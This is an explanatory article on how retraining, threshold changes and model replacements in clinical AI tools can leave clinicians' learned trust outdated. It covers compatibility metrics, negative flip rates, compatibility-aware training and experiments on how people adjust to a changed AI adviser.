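# Clinicians' outdated beliefs about AI tools after software updates

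## How an update can make a clinician's knowledge of an AI tool wrong

Hospitals and clinics use AI tools to read scans, estimate a patient's risk, raise alerts and draft notes, and in most of these uses a clinician decides what to do with the tool's advice. A clinician who works with a tool for months learns which kinds of case it handles well and which deserve a second look. If the developer then retrains the tool, replaces it or adjusts a setting, that knowledge may no longer be correct. The clinician's decisions can then get worse even if the new version is more accurate.

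### What a clinician learns about a tool

Researchers call this working knowledge a mental model, meaning a user's beliefs about what a tool does, when it is right and when it errs. A good mental model helps a doctor decide which recommendations to check, since checking all of them from scratch would save no time and checking none would let through every mistake the software makes.

A clinician using an AI tool is trying to learn what *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the error boundary, the line between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the model's output *h(x)*, and returns true if the output is correct and false if it is not. The clinician's mental model is another function, *m*, which returns true for the cases where she trusts the tool. She never sees *f*, so she has to estimate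 it from the cases she encounters, using features that may differ from the tool's. For example, she may know that a patient skips his tablets, which the record omits, while the software may have laboratory results that she has not read yet.

The person improves this estimate by following or overriding the tool's recommendation in each case and then seeing whether that was the right choice. Bansal and colleagues studied this process with a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin told online workers whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The right answers were random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. Accepting correct advice paid 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, and worked out that colour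 was irrelevant only after losing money several times on small blue ones. Her belief had been too narrow for most of the game. A belief can also be too broad, as when a worker distrusts all small objects because Marvin fails on small circles.

Workers learned simple, consistent failures more easily. When Marvin's errors could fall on either side of the rule, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50% however long they played. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

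Clinicians learn in a messier setting. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a study of software that drafts notes from a consultation, clinicians described starting out anxious and then finding particular faults. One had seen the software invent clinical findings, such as a euphoric mood in a patient who was not euphoric. An attentive reader can spot such an error the same day. A wrong forecast of readmission is harder to spot because it takes weeks to learn whether the patient comes back to hospital. If the doctor acted on the forecast and the patient stays well, it may be unclear whether the forecast was wrong or the treatment worked. Clinicians' mental models of predictive tools therefore probably form slowly and stay rough, and there is little reason to expect them to change any faster.

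### Following too much, following too little

Where *m* and *f* disagree, the clinician either over-relies on the tool, following it where it is wrong, or under-relies on it, overriding or ignoring it where it is right. Ten of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. The review also covers studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, or sharply lost trust in a tool after seeing errors even though it was performing within expected bounds.

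People can misjudge a tool even if it never changes. An update can also make a judgement that was correct on Friday wrong by Monday, through no fault of the clinician.

Many tools compute a score and compare it with a threshold, above which the output counts as positive or triggers an alert, so the error boundary depends on the threshold as well as the model. Raising the threshold makes the tool flag fewer patients but miss more of the sick ones, while lowering it causes more false alarms. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of mammography machine cut the number of mammograms that the AI flagged by nearly a third, with no change to the algorithm. A radiologist who had learned how much to trust a flag under one setting would have to relearn it under the other.

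### Why the software changes

The usual reason for updating an AI tool is dataset shift. An AI model learns patterns from past data, and it becomes less accurate when the patients or measurements it is used on no longer resemble that data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For example, a laboratory might adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, so that a detectable level no longer means what it did. An urban hospital might buy rural practices and begin treating a different mix of patients. News of a celebrity's diagnosis might lead people with few or no symptoms to ask for tests.

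Retraining on newer data is the standard remedy, but a retrained model may perform better overall and still fail on cases its predecessor got right. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes software that was trained on scans of healthy eyes and did badly on eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. One question in retraining it was how to teach it the diseased anatomy without making it worse on healthy eyes, a loss that machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even changing the order in which a learning algorithm receives its training data can produce a substantially different model, according to Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025).

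Several kinds of change can move the error boundary, and they differ in who is in a position to warn the clinician:

- Retraining fits the same design to newer or local data. If two hospitals retrain their copies separately, the copies drift apart, and a doctor who works at both can meet a changed tool just by crossing town.
- A new version may bring a redesigned model, new functions or repairs to the code. The developer in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* made both redesigns and repairs. The redesigns went through full calibration testing, while the study team considered repeat testing after a code repair redundant.
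- A new threshold leaves every score as it was and changes which scores become alerts. The hospital itself may make this change.
- A replaced underlying model is a risk for products built on another company's AI, such as a note-writing tool that runs on a general language model. The screen can look exactly the same afterwards.
- An upstream change alters what the tool receives while the tool stays the same. Routine updates to an electronic record system can change how the system defines a variable, as Finlayson and colleagues warn. Ong and colleagues give the case of an eye-imaging platform whose upgrade changed the resolution and metadata of the images it exported.

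An upstream change belongs here, although it is not strictly an update to the AI tool, because it also changes how the tool behaves while the clinician's beliefs about it stay the same. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, would add redesigned interfaces and altered oversight procedures to the list. These can change how a user should read an output even if the output is identical.

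### A more accurate tool and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical doctor who uses a 95% accurate AI tool to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. She enrols those at risk in a costly support programme. After a year, she has learned that she can trust the tool on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate, but she does not know that it errs on elderly patients.

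Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool for 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, none on elderly patients. She follows it for elderly patients, checks the other 800 herself and catches all 50 errors. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients. If she still doesn't check those patients, she misses all 20.

| | Old version | New version, old belief | New version, corrected belief |
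|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors on 200 elderly patients | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tool's errors on 800 other patients | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients the doctor checks | 800 (the others) | 800 (the others) | 200 (the elderly) |
| Errors she catches | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Errors left in the team's decisions | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The update cuts the tool's errors from 50 to 20, but the team's errors rise from 0 to 20 because the doctor's belief about where the tool fails is outdated. She still makes the same 800 checks, which now find no errors. If she knew where the errors had moved, she could keep the team's errors at zero with a quarter of the checks. A developer could easily miss this problem because the new version is still right on 930 of the 950 cases that the old version got right. That gives it a compatibility score of about 98%, a measure that the next section explains.

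How much of this depends on the doctor being perfect? Suppose her checks catch only a share *c* of the errors they could catch, and that she never overturns correct advice. Then:

team errors = tool's errors where she trusts it + (1 − *c*) × tool's errors where she checks it

With the old version, 50 × (1 − *c*) errors go uncaught. With the new version and the old belief, 20 do, whatever *c* is. The two numbers are equal at *c* = 0.6, so a doctor who used to catch fewer than 30 of the 50 errors would miss fewer after the update, even with an outdated mental model. The update could do the most harm to teams that had learned the old tool well and checked it carefully. A real doctor would also notice something odd about a few of the 20 patients, and Bansal and colleagues claim only that she might act wrongly for some of them. The example shows that the harm is possible, but it takes experiments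 to find out whether people behave this way. The same group ran one with online workers.

Fixing a tool's weakness can cause the opposite problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool misjudged 30 of every 100 dialysis patients. The ward's doctors misjudge 15 when they decide alone, so they learned to ignore the tool for this group. An update then cuts its errors to 5. Doctors who keep overriding it still misjudge 15 patients, when following it would reduce that to 5. Because their results haven't got worse since the update, nothing prompts anyone to check, and the ten avoidable errors can continue for as long as the habit does.

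### How a belief stays outdated

An outdated mental model can survive for four quite different reasons, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes nobody in the clinic knows that anything has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that usable information about a change may not exist, because nobody tracked or documented it. Upstream changes seem especially prone to this. The IT department that updates a record system may not know that a risk score depends on one of its fields, and the company that makes the risk score may never hear of the update.

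In other cases, people hear about the update but not what it changed. Developers often fail to revise their documentation, according to Hatherley, and a comparison of two versions' overall performance is usually too broad to help with a particular patient. The details may also be in a technical document that a clinician has no time to read during acute care. Hatherley calls the result update opacity, meaning that users cannot tell why the new version gives a different output from the old one on the same input. They may then assume that the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research which found that users often keep trusting a system even when an update has made it perform worse. In the readmission example, a true notice that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98% would give the doctor a reason to check less, even though it contained no information about elderly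 patients.

Even clinicians who fully understand an update may keep their old habits. Direct evidence is thin, but studies of how people learn from feedback suggest the same. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel-planning and image questions. After each trial, participants saw whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating did not change. The researchers caution that an unchanged rating may reflect rounding or hide a small change of mind. The participants were also learning from ordinary feedback, and nobody told them that the AI had changed. Doctors may not be much better at this. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians also struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

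The evidence a doctor sees after an update can also be weak. In the readmission example, the new version is still right for 180 of the 200 elderly patients. Most of what the doctor sees therefore agrees with what she already believed, which encourages her to carry on as before even if she has read the release notes.

Finally, the old belief may come from a protocol, a training slide or a colleague's advice, and few people on a ward test a tool for themselves. Researchers who study teams use the term "shared mental models" for a common understanding of the team's goals, roles and capabilities, and "transactive memory" for the team's knowledge of who knows what. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* extends transactive memory to AI tools: the team also needs an accurate picture of what the tool knows and when to trust its outputs.

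Clinicians pass on what they learn about where a tool makes errors. For example, a doctor might find that the readmission tool is reliable for elderly patients and tell her colleagues, and someone might then add this to the discharge protocol and the induction slides. This is mostly helpful, because newcomers don't have to repeat the mistakes the first doctor learned from. But a nurse who joins after the update learns the old version's error boundary on her first day, even though she has never used that version, so the outdated belief survives staff turnover.

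A written rule is also harder to correct from experience than a private hunch. A doctor who notices new errors among elderly patients can quickly change her own mind. To change the team's practice, she has to convince her colleagues and get the protocol amended, and until then anyone who follows the protocol is doing what the hospital asked. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* warns that an update can likewise make a previously valid explanation of how a tool reasons obsolete or misleading. The article on simulation recommends that teams start training exercises with a briefing on the AI's role, scope and known limitations, which is sensible provided somebody rewrites the briefing when the tool changes.

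## Measuring whether an update keeps what users relied on

In the readmission example, the new version was wrong about 20 elderly patients whom the old version had judged correctly. A developer could have found those 20 before release, without asking the doctor anything, by running both versions on stored records with known outcomes. A new error is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and most measures of compatibility count new errors.

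### Counting new errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed two strict definitions and a score. Write *h*₁ for the old version, *h*₂ for the new one, *y* for the right answer and, as before, *m* for the user's mental model. An update is locally compatible with that user if, for every case *x*:

if *m*(*x*) is true and *h*₁(*x*) = *y*, then *h*₂(*x*) = *y*

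So wherever she trusted the old version and it was right, the new version must be right too. An update is globally compatible if the same holds whatever anyone believes:

if *h*₁(*x*) = *y*, then *h*₂(*x*) = *y*

A globally compatible update is locally compatible with every possible user. Neither definition is much use as a test, though. Nobody can observe *m* directly, and a single new error anywhere is enough to fail the global condition. The compatibility score replaces the yes-or-no answer with a fraction:

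*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The readmission update scores 930/950, or 0.979. That sounds reassuring, but it is the worst score the update could have had. The new version makes only 20 errors in total, so it cannot make more than 20 new ones. If the two versions have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, then:

*C* ≥ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) ÷ *a*₁

An update that raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.98 can only score between 0.979 and 1, and the harmful update scores 0.979.

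The score falls to 0 only if the new version gets wrong every case that the old one got right, which cannot happen when both versions are right more than half the time. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but all 20 errors in the example are new and the score is not 0.

A bigger problem is that the score takes no account of where the new errors fall. Suppose again that the doctor trusts the tool on elderly patients and catches every error among the rest. Here are three updates that each make 20 errors, all of them new:

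| Where the new errors fall | New errors on elderly patients | New errors on other patients | Compatibility score | Errors left in the team's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on elderly patients | 20 | 0 | 0.979 | 20 |
| In proportion to patient numbers | 4 | 16 | 0.979 | 4 |
| All on other patients | 0 | 20 | 0.979 | 0 |

The update in the last row is locally compatible with this doctor, although it is no more globally compatible than the others. Computing the score for each patient group would distinguish the updates. In the first row, the score is 180/200, or 0.90, for elderly patients and 1 for everyone else. But the developer has to know to split by age, and the right feature to split by depends on what users believe.

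Machine-learning researchers often report the negative flip rate instead. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it as new errors divided by all cases, which gives 2% in the readmission example. Some later papers use the same name but divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 2.1%. The two rates are close for an accurate tool but can differ a lot for an inaccurate one.

### When the tool ranks patients

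A developer needs a threshold to count a case as right or wrong, but many clinical tools have no single threshold. An emergency department may see the highest-risk patients first, and two surgeons may operate at different levels of predicted risk. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, construct an example in which both the old and new versions rank every patient who has the outcome above every patient who doesn't. The update has therefore lost nothing, but its compatibility score is 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending on where the developer puts the new threshold.

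Their alternative builds on a common measure of ranking, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. To compute it, one takes every pair made up of one patient with the outcome and one without, and counts the pairs that the tool orders correctly. Rank-based compatibility applies the idea of the compatibility score to the same pairs:

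*C*ᴿ = pairs that both versions order correctly ÷ pairs that the old version ordered correctly

Their worked example has 11 patients and 30 such pairs. The old version labels 9 patients correctly and orders 26 pairs correctly. The new version does better on both, with 10 patients and 28 pairs correct. However, it mislabels one patient whom the old version had labelled correctly, which gives a compatibility score of 8/9, or 0.89. It also misorders one pair that the old version had ordered correctly, which gives a rank-based compatibility of 25/26, or 0.96. The same update gets different scores on the two measures, so a compatibility figure means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

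Rank-based compatibility has a floor of the same form. If the new version's AUROC is at least as high as the old one's, and both are above 0.5:

*C*ᴿ ≥ (AUROC of old + AUROC of new − 1) ÷ AUROC of old

In the 11-patient example, the floor is 24/26, so the update is halfway between the worst possible result and a perfect one. Reporting the floor next to the score would make the score easier to interpret, especially because Ötles and colleagues say nobody yet knows what counts as an excellent value. They suggest choosing the measure based on how clinicians use the tool, with the compatibility score for cases where a fixed threshold triggers an alert and the rank-based measure for cases where the decision depends on circumstances, such as how full the emergency department is.

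### Retraining on patient records

Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of ordinary updates by training an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting death in hospital, reoffending by criminal defendants and credit risk. The extra data improved performance, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, meaning that the new versions got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old versions had got right.

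These numbers probably overstate the problem for a mature product. Two of the three tasks are outside medicine, and few hospitals would deploy a model trained on 200 patients. Two weak models can also disagree on more cases than two accurate ones. The floor formula implies that a score of 0.40 is possible only if at least one of the two versions is right on no more than about 63% of cases.

Ötles and colleagues tested a similar update on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. Of 8,577 patients, the researchers used 1,000 to build the old version, 5,000 to build the new one and 2,577 for testing, and they repeated this 40 times with different splits. Updates trained in the standard way, and then chosen partly for compatibility, had a rank-based compatibility of 0.947 (95% confidence interval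 0.932 to 0.963). These updates misordered about one in twenty of the patient pairs that the old version had ordered correctly.

A developer who retrains a model repeatedly also has to choose which data to use. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies using glucose-monitor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. The strategies were to retrain it on all past data, retrain it on a random sample of past data, retrain it on only the newest batch, or leave the original model unchanged.

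Models from consecutive rounds of retraining disagreed on 0% to 7% of predictions. A changed prediction can correct an error or introduce one, so at most 7% of predictions were new errors. Among patients from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions change, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The same was true of 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. Leaving the model unchanged led to worse performance than retraining it on all past data, with average AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65 in the comparison by sex. Retraining on only the newest batch also gave 0.61, so it disrupted users' expectations without improving average performance. None of these models predicted well, and a more accurate model might change less between updates.

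Some of this movement is due to chance. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports how much one patient's predicted risk can change when a developer fits the same kind of model to a different sample of training data. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the predictions of a small neural network trained on 500 examples fell in an interval 49 percentage points wide. With 5,000 examples the interval was 15 points wide, and with a simple logistic regression it was 8. A patient near an alert threshold can therefore gain or lose an alert after an update for no medical reason.

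The most worrying result concerns updates that add a new kind of data. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated two updates to an emergency department tool that predicts, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital will admit. One update retrained the tool on its old inputs. The other added laboratory results, which were available within three hours of arrival for 83% of the 78,475 visits studied.

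Adding laboratory results raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. A list of the 20% of patients at highest risk included 38.4% of admitted patients, up from 35.9% with plain retraining. But among admitted patients with no laboratory results yet, the list included only 4.2%, down from 18.8%. In a typical test set, that meant 38 of about 889 such patients instead of 167. At a second hospital, the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

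Much of the loss came from the model learning a real pattern. Doctors tend to order tests for sicker patients, so an untested patient is probably at lower risk. The model's average predicted chance of admission for untested patients was 26.7%, closer to the true 22.7% than the plain retrain's 33.9%. But untested patients now ranked below tested ones. A triage doctor who had learned that the list usually included some of the sick patients still waiting for tests would be relying on something the tool had largely stopped doing.

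The update removed more than three-quarters of one patient group's alerts, but she would have seen little sign of this in its rank-based compatibility score. Siddappa and colleagues split the pairs of patients by whether neither, one or both had laboratory results. In each category, the update reversed between 4.9% and 5.8% of the pairs that had been ranked correctly. Overall rank-based compatibility was therefore about 0.94 to 0.95, nearly the same as for the standard updates on MIMIC-III.

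### When the underlying model is a language model

Replacing a product's underlying language model can also introduce new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on one benchmark only from 72.74% to 72.91%, while 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong. Slightly more went from wrong to right, so the change in average accuracy does not show how many answers changed.

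Sheng and Lu (2026) found the same pattern even in upgrades that clearly raised average accuracy. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, they compared six pairs of open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025, with average gains of 4 to 29 percentage points. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. In five of the upgrades, the older model solved between 43 and 125 problems in a small programming test, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8%. These models are small by late-2026 standards, so the rates may not apply to the systems that clinical products now use.

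The rate also depends on the instructions the product gives the model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 turned 4.8% of the formerly correct judgements into errors with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A company that sells a note-writing tool therefore has to run the comparison with its own prompts rather than rely on the model supplier's figures.

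Medical studies of chatbots over time seldom report new errors, though readers can sometimes work them out. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, gave GPT-4 191 multiple-choice questions from the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Correct answers rose from 168 to 179. Because the later version made only 12 errors, it must have correctly answered at least 156 of the 168 questions the earlier version got right, for a compatibility score of at least 0.93.

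McNemar's test, which compares the number of repaired answers with the number of newly wrong ones, narrows this down. It gave *p* = 0.027, which in the test's exact form matches 16 repairs and 5 new errors and would make the score 163/168, or 0.97. By the same reasoning, the figures for each subject imply no new errors in diagnosis, investigation or pharmacology, so all five would be in management and core medical knowledge, where the totals rose by one question each. The five new errors are plausible but not established, because they are inferred from a *p*-value and another *p*-value in the paper is impossible given the counts beside it.

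Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question without any update. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, ChatGPT-4 answered 47 of 51 questions correctly on the first day. Fifteen days later, it got two of those 47 wrong, and nothing ties the change to a known update. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* covers a longer interval, during which the chatbot versions did change. Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, with some answers moving closer to the guidelines and others further away. To separate the effect of an update from chance, a tester would have to ask each version every question several times, or make each model always choose its most probable next word, as Sheng and Lu did.

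Changing the files a model consults can also introduce new errors. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) compares medical agents' answers before and after an automatic revision of their written instruction files, called skills. With the revised files, GPT-5.5 went from 7 to 13 correct answers on 13 clinical tasks. A model called Atria went from 10 to 8, correcting one earlier error but making three new ones. In all three cases, Atria had originally read a reference file on study design and correctly excluded a study, but after the revision it didn't open the file and included the study. Thirteen tasks are very few, but the result suggests that an update has to be tested separately with each model that will use it.

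### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers can also build compatibility into the training itself. A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, *L*, which is a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second quantity, *D*, which they call dissonance. The developer first runs the old version on the training data and marks the cases it gets right. Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on the marked cases and zero on all the others. The new version then learns by reducing:

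(1 − *λ*) × *L* + *λ* × *D*

The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much compatibility matters. A case that the old version got right always counts in full, because the two parts of the formula add up to *L*, while a case it got wrong counts only 1 − *λ* as much. At *λ* = 0.5, the old version's mistakes count half as much as its successes, and at *λ* = 1 the new version learns nothing from the cases the old one got wrong. Reducing the weight of these cases protects what already worked, but it also helps explain why a high *λ* lowers accuracy.

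Bansal and colleagues also tried two variants that reward the new version for matching the old one's output, either on every case or only on cases the old version got right. Both gave a worse trade-off. Matching the old version on every case reproduces its mistakes. Limiting this to the cases it got right is safer, but still pulls the new version towards the old one's confidence. For example, if the old version was right with 55% confidence, imitation holds back a new version that could have learned to give the same answer with 90% confidence. Dissonance avoids this problem because it compares the new version with the right answer.

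For tools that rank patients, Ötles and colleagues add rank-based compatibility to the loss. There is a technical obstacle, because a pair is either in the right order or not, and training needs a quantity that changes gradually as the model changes. They therefore replace each yes-or-no with a smooth curve that is close to 1 when the sicker patient scores well above the other, close to 0 when the order is clearly wrong, and in between when the scores are similar. With *C̃*ᴿ for this smoothed compatibility, training reduces:

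*α* × ordinary loss + (1 − *α*) × (1 − *C̃*ᴿ)

On MIMIC-III, with equal weights in training and in choosing the final model, the new loss raised rank-based compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The gain is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it removes about a third of the newly misordered pairs. AUROC changed by −0.009 (interval −0.030 to 0.011). The comparison somewhat favored ordinary training, which could choose the best of 150 candidate updates, whereas the new loss had three for each setting of *α*.

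Both methods give equal protection to every case the old version got right, although each user relies on only some of those cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises her tool's overall accuracy from 70% to 90%, but its accuracy on faces falls to 60%. The paper adds two terms to the formula. One gives extra weight to all of a particular user's past cases, and the other to just the past cases that the old version got right for that user.

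They tested this on data about students answering exercises, census incomes and reoffending, but not on clinical data. They measured the area under the curve that plots accuracy against compatibility. Personalising improved it by around 20% on average. In one group of ten students, it improved by more than 300% for one and got slightly worse for three. Students whose exercises differed most from everyone else's tended to benefit most. The method is a practical approximation to local compatibility, but it uses the cases a person has seen instead of the cases where she trusts the tool. In a hospital, two doctors could also get different predictions for the same patient, which seems hard to accept on a ward where they share decisions.

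Results for other kinds of model are mixed. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories, which can leave less room between the old ones. Its training method uses the old model as a teacher for the old categories and a separately trained model for the new ones. The method in *MUSCLE* cut new errors by 41% and raised accuracy in the Llama upgrade, but it increased new errors by 8% in an upgrade of the Phi model.

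Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the cases where the new one seems likely to go wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases in three upgrades. The old model corrected between 29% and 40% of the new errors, but it also replaced some of the new model's right answers with wrong ones. Only one of the three upgrades clearly benefited, by 1.8 percentage points. No single warning sign worked across tasks and upgrades.

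### What compatibility leaves out

All of these methods measure models, but the harm from an update depends on what people believe. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how rank-based compatibility relates to users' mental models, and they say the measure needs studies with people. Siddappa and colleagues describe the measure as a stand-in for clinicians' expectations and ran no user study. Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with people, which the next section describes, but the participants were online workers, not clinicians.

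Developers naturally test a new version against the one it replaces, but a doctor may still be relying on what she learned about the tool five versions ago. If each of the five updates since then loses 2% of the cases that the previous version got right, together they could lose around a tenth of the cases that her version got right. Developers could also compare each release with earlier versions, which would take little extra work if they have kept them.

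Compatibility scores also don't measure repairs. For the dialysis patients in the first section, an update cut the tool's errors from 30 in 100 to 5, but the doctors went on overriding it. If none of the 5 is new, the compatibility score is a perfect 1, even though the doctors' mental model is badly outdated. An update that changed nothing would also score 1. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at whether correct behaviour survives. They suggest studying incorrect rankings too, because earlier experiments found that a tool's errors shape users' mental models. Siddappa and colleagues provide a measure of repairs, the share of previously misordered pairs that the update corrects. The equivalent for the dialysis patients would be 25 repairs out of 30, or 83%. A high figure for one group of patients would show the developer where users are likely to under-rely on the new version.

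Making an update more compatible can reduce its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues reply that the developer controls this trade-off and can often improve compatibility while keeping the update accurate. Ötles and colleagues found that 57 of the 121 combinations of settings they tried improved compatibility without a statistically significant loss of AUROC. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an interval that reaches down to −0.030 doesn't rule out a loss large enough to matter.

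Siddappa and colleagues, who applied the rank-based loss with fewer candidate models, measured the drop in performance more precisely. In the admission task, AUROC fell by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.013), and among patients without laboratory results, the share of old ranking errors that the update repaired fell by 8.6 percentage points. This affects everyone, including new staff who never learned the old version. A modest *λ* looks sensible where many experienced users rely on a tool and can't easily be retrained. The case for a high *λ* is weak, since it preserves old beliefs by giving up some of the improvement the update was meant to bring.

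The rank-based loss didn't solve the problem of missing alerts either. It raised the share of admitted, untested patients who appeared on the list from 4.2% to 11.3%, still well below the 18.8% under plain retraining. Even an update that preserved the exact order among untested patients put only 7.3% of the admitted ones on the list, because tested patients moved above them in the ranking.

The fix that worked changed the list rather than the model. Siddappa and colleagues used separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results, so that each group kept its previous share of the alerts. The list then caught 18.7% of the untested patients who were admitted and 38.1% of all admitted patients, close to the 38.4% under the plain update. For Black patients without results, the rate recovered only to 11.7%, compared with 14.2% under plain retraining, so a hospital that tried this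 would still need to check each group separately.

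## Experiments on how people respond when an AI adviser changes

Researchers can use stored patient records to find cases that a tool got right before an update and gets wrong after it. To find out whether people then make worse decisions, they need an experiment in which the adviser changes while people are using it. Most participants in the experiments below were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so the results are better evidence of how people's beliefs lag behind a tool in general than of how doctors' beliefs do.

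### An update halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2019, using the assembly-line game from the first section. The game paid workers 4 cents for accepting correct advice and took away 16 for accepting wrong advice. Workers could also check an object themselves, which paid nothing. At round 75 of 150, an adviser that was right 85% of the time replaced one that was right 80% of the time. The new adviser made a different set of errors for each of three groups of workers.

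The payoffs make the score a good measure of what workers knew. A worker who accepted all the advice would earn, on average:

before the update: 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents a round

after the update: 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent a round

Checking everything also earned nothing, so in the first half workers could make money only by learning when the adviser failed. In the second half, a worker with no idea where the errors were could still make about 75 cents by accepting everything.

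The same arithmetic shows how much a worker loses by relying on an outdated mental model. The table below compares a compatible update, in which the new adviser errs only on objects the worker had already learned to check, with an incompatible one, in which it errs only on objects where she had learned to trust the advice. Both are extreme cases.

| What the worker does | Old adviser | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
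|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 cents | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |
| Accepts only where the old adviser was right | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Accepts only where the current adviser is right | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

The earnings of a worker who knew the old adviser perfectly would drop from 3.2 cents a round to 0.2 after the incompatible update. She would earn more by ignoring what she had learned and accepting all the advice, as she would whenever more than 11 of the new adviser's 15 errors per 100 rounds are on objects where she trusts it. After the compatible update she would lose nothing, and relearning would gain her only 0.2 cents a round. The game therefore detects over-reliance well but under-reliance poorly.

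The incompatible update lowered the real workers' team scores even though the adviser had become more accurate, and scores recovered only as people learned where the new errors were. Workers who received a compatible update could benefit from the improvement, according to *Creating better AI partners*, a summary by Microsoft, where several of the researchers worked.

This is good evidence that the harm can happen, but weaker evidence about its size. The researchers extrapolated how workers would have scored without an update rather than measuring it, so the claim that the incompatible update was worse than no update depends on that extrapolation being right. The comparison between compatible and incompatible updates doesn't depend on it.

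The game also made relearning about as easy as possible, because workers saw the result of each decision immediately and an adviser with a 15% error rate made about 11 errors in the remaining 75 rounds. But the workers had no expertise to use in judging the advice, whereas a doctor who gets strange advice about a patient can consider whether it makes medical sense. Microsoft describes the game's software as abstracting away the specifics of problem-solving, and lists users with varying expertise among its planned extensions.

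### Noticing an update that nobody announced

An outdated belief is easier to correct if the user realises that the tool has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people can tell without being informed. In the experiment, 252 online participants used face-recognition software to look for other photographs of people in American Civil War portraits. Each participant did eight searches. In each search, the software used a Microsoft model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random, and participants then rated how similar the model seemed to the one in the previous search.

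In a small benchmark, the old model returned about 378 candidate photographs per search and the new one about 20. Participants could see the number of results when they compared searches, yet only 48.9% of their answers were right, about the same as guessing.

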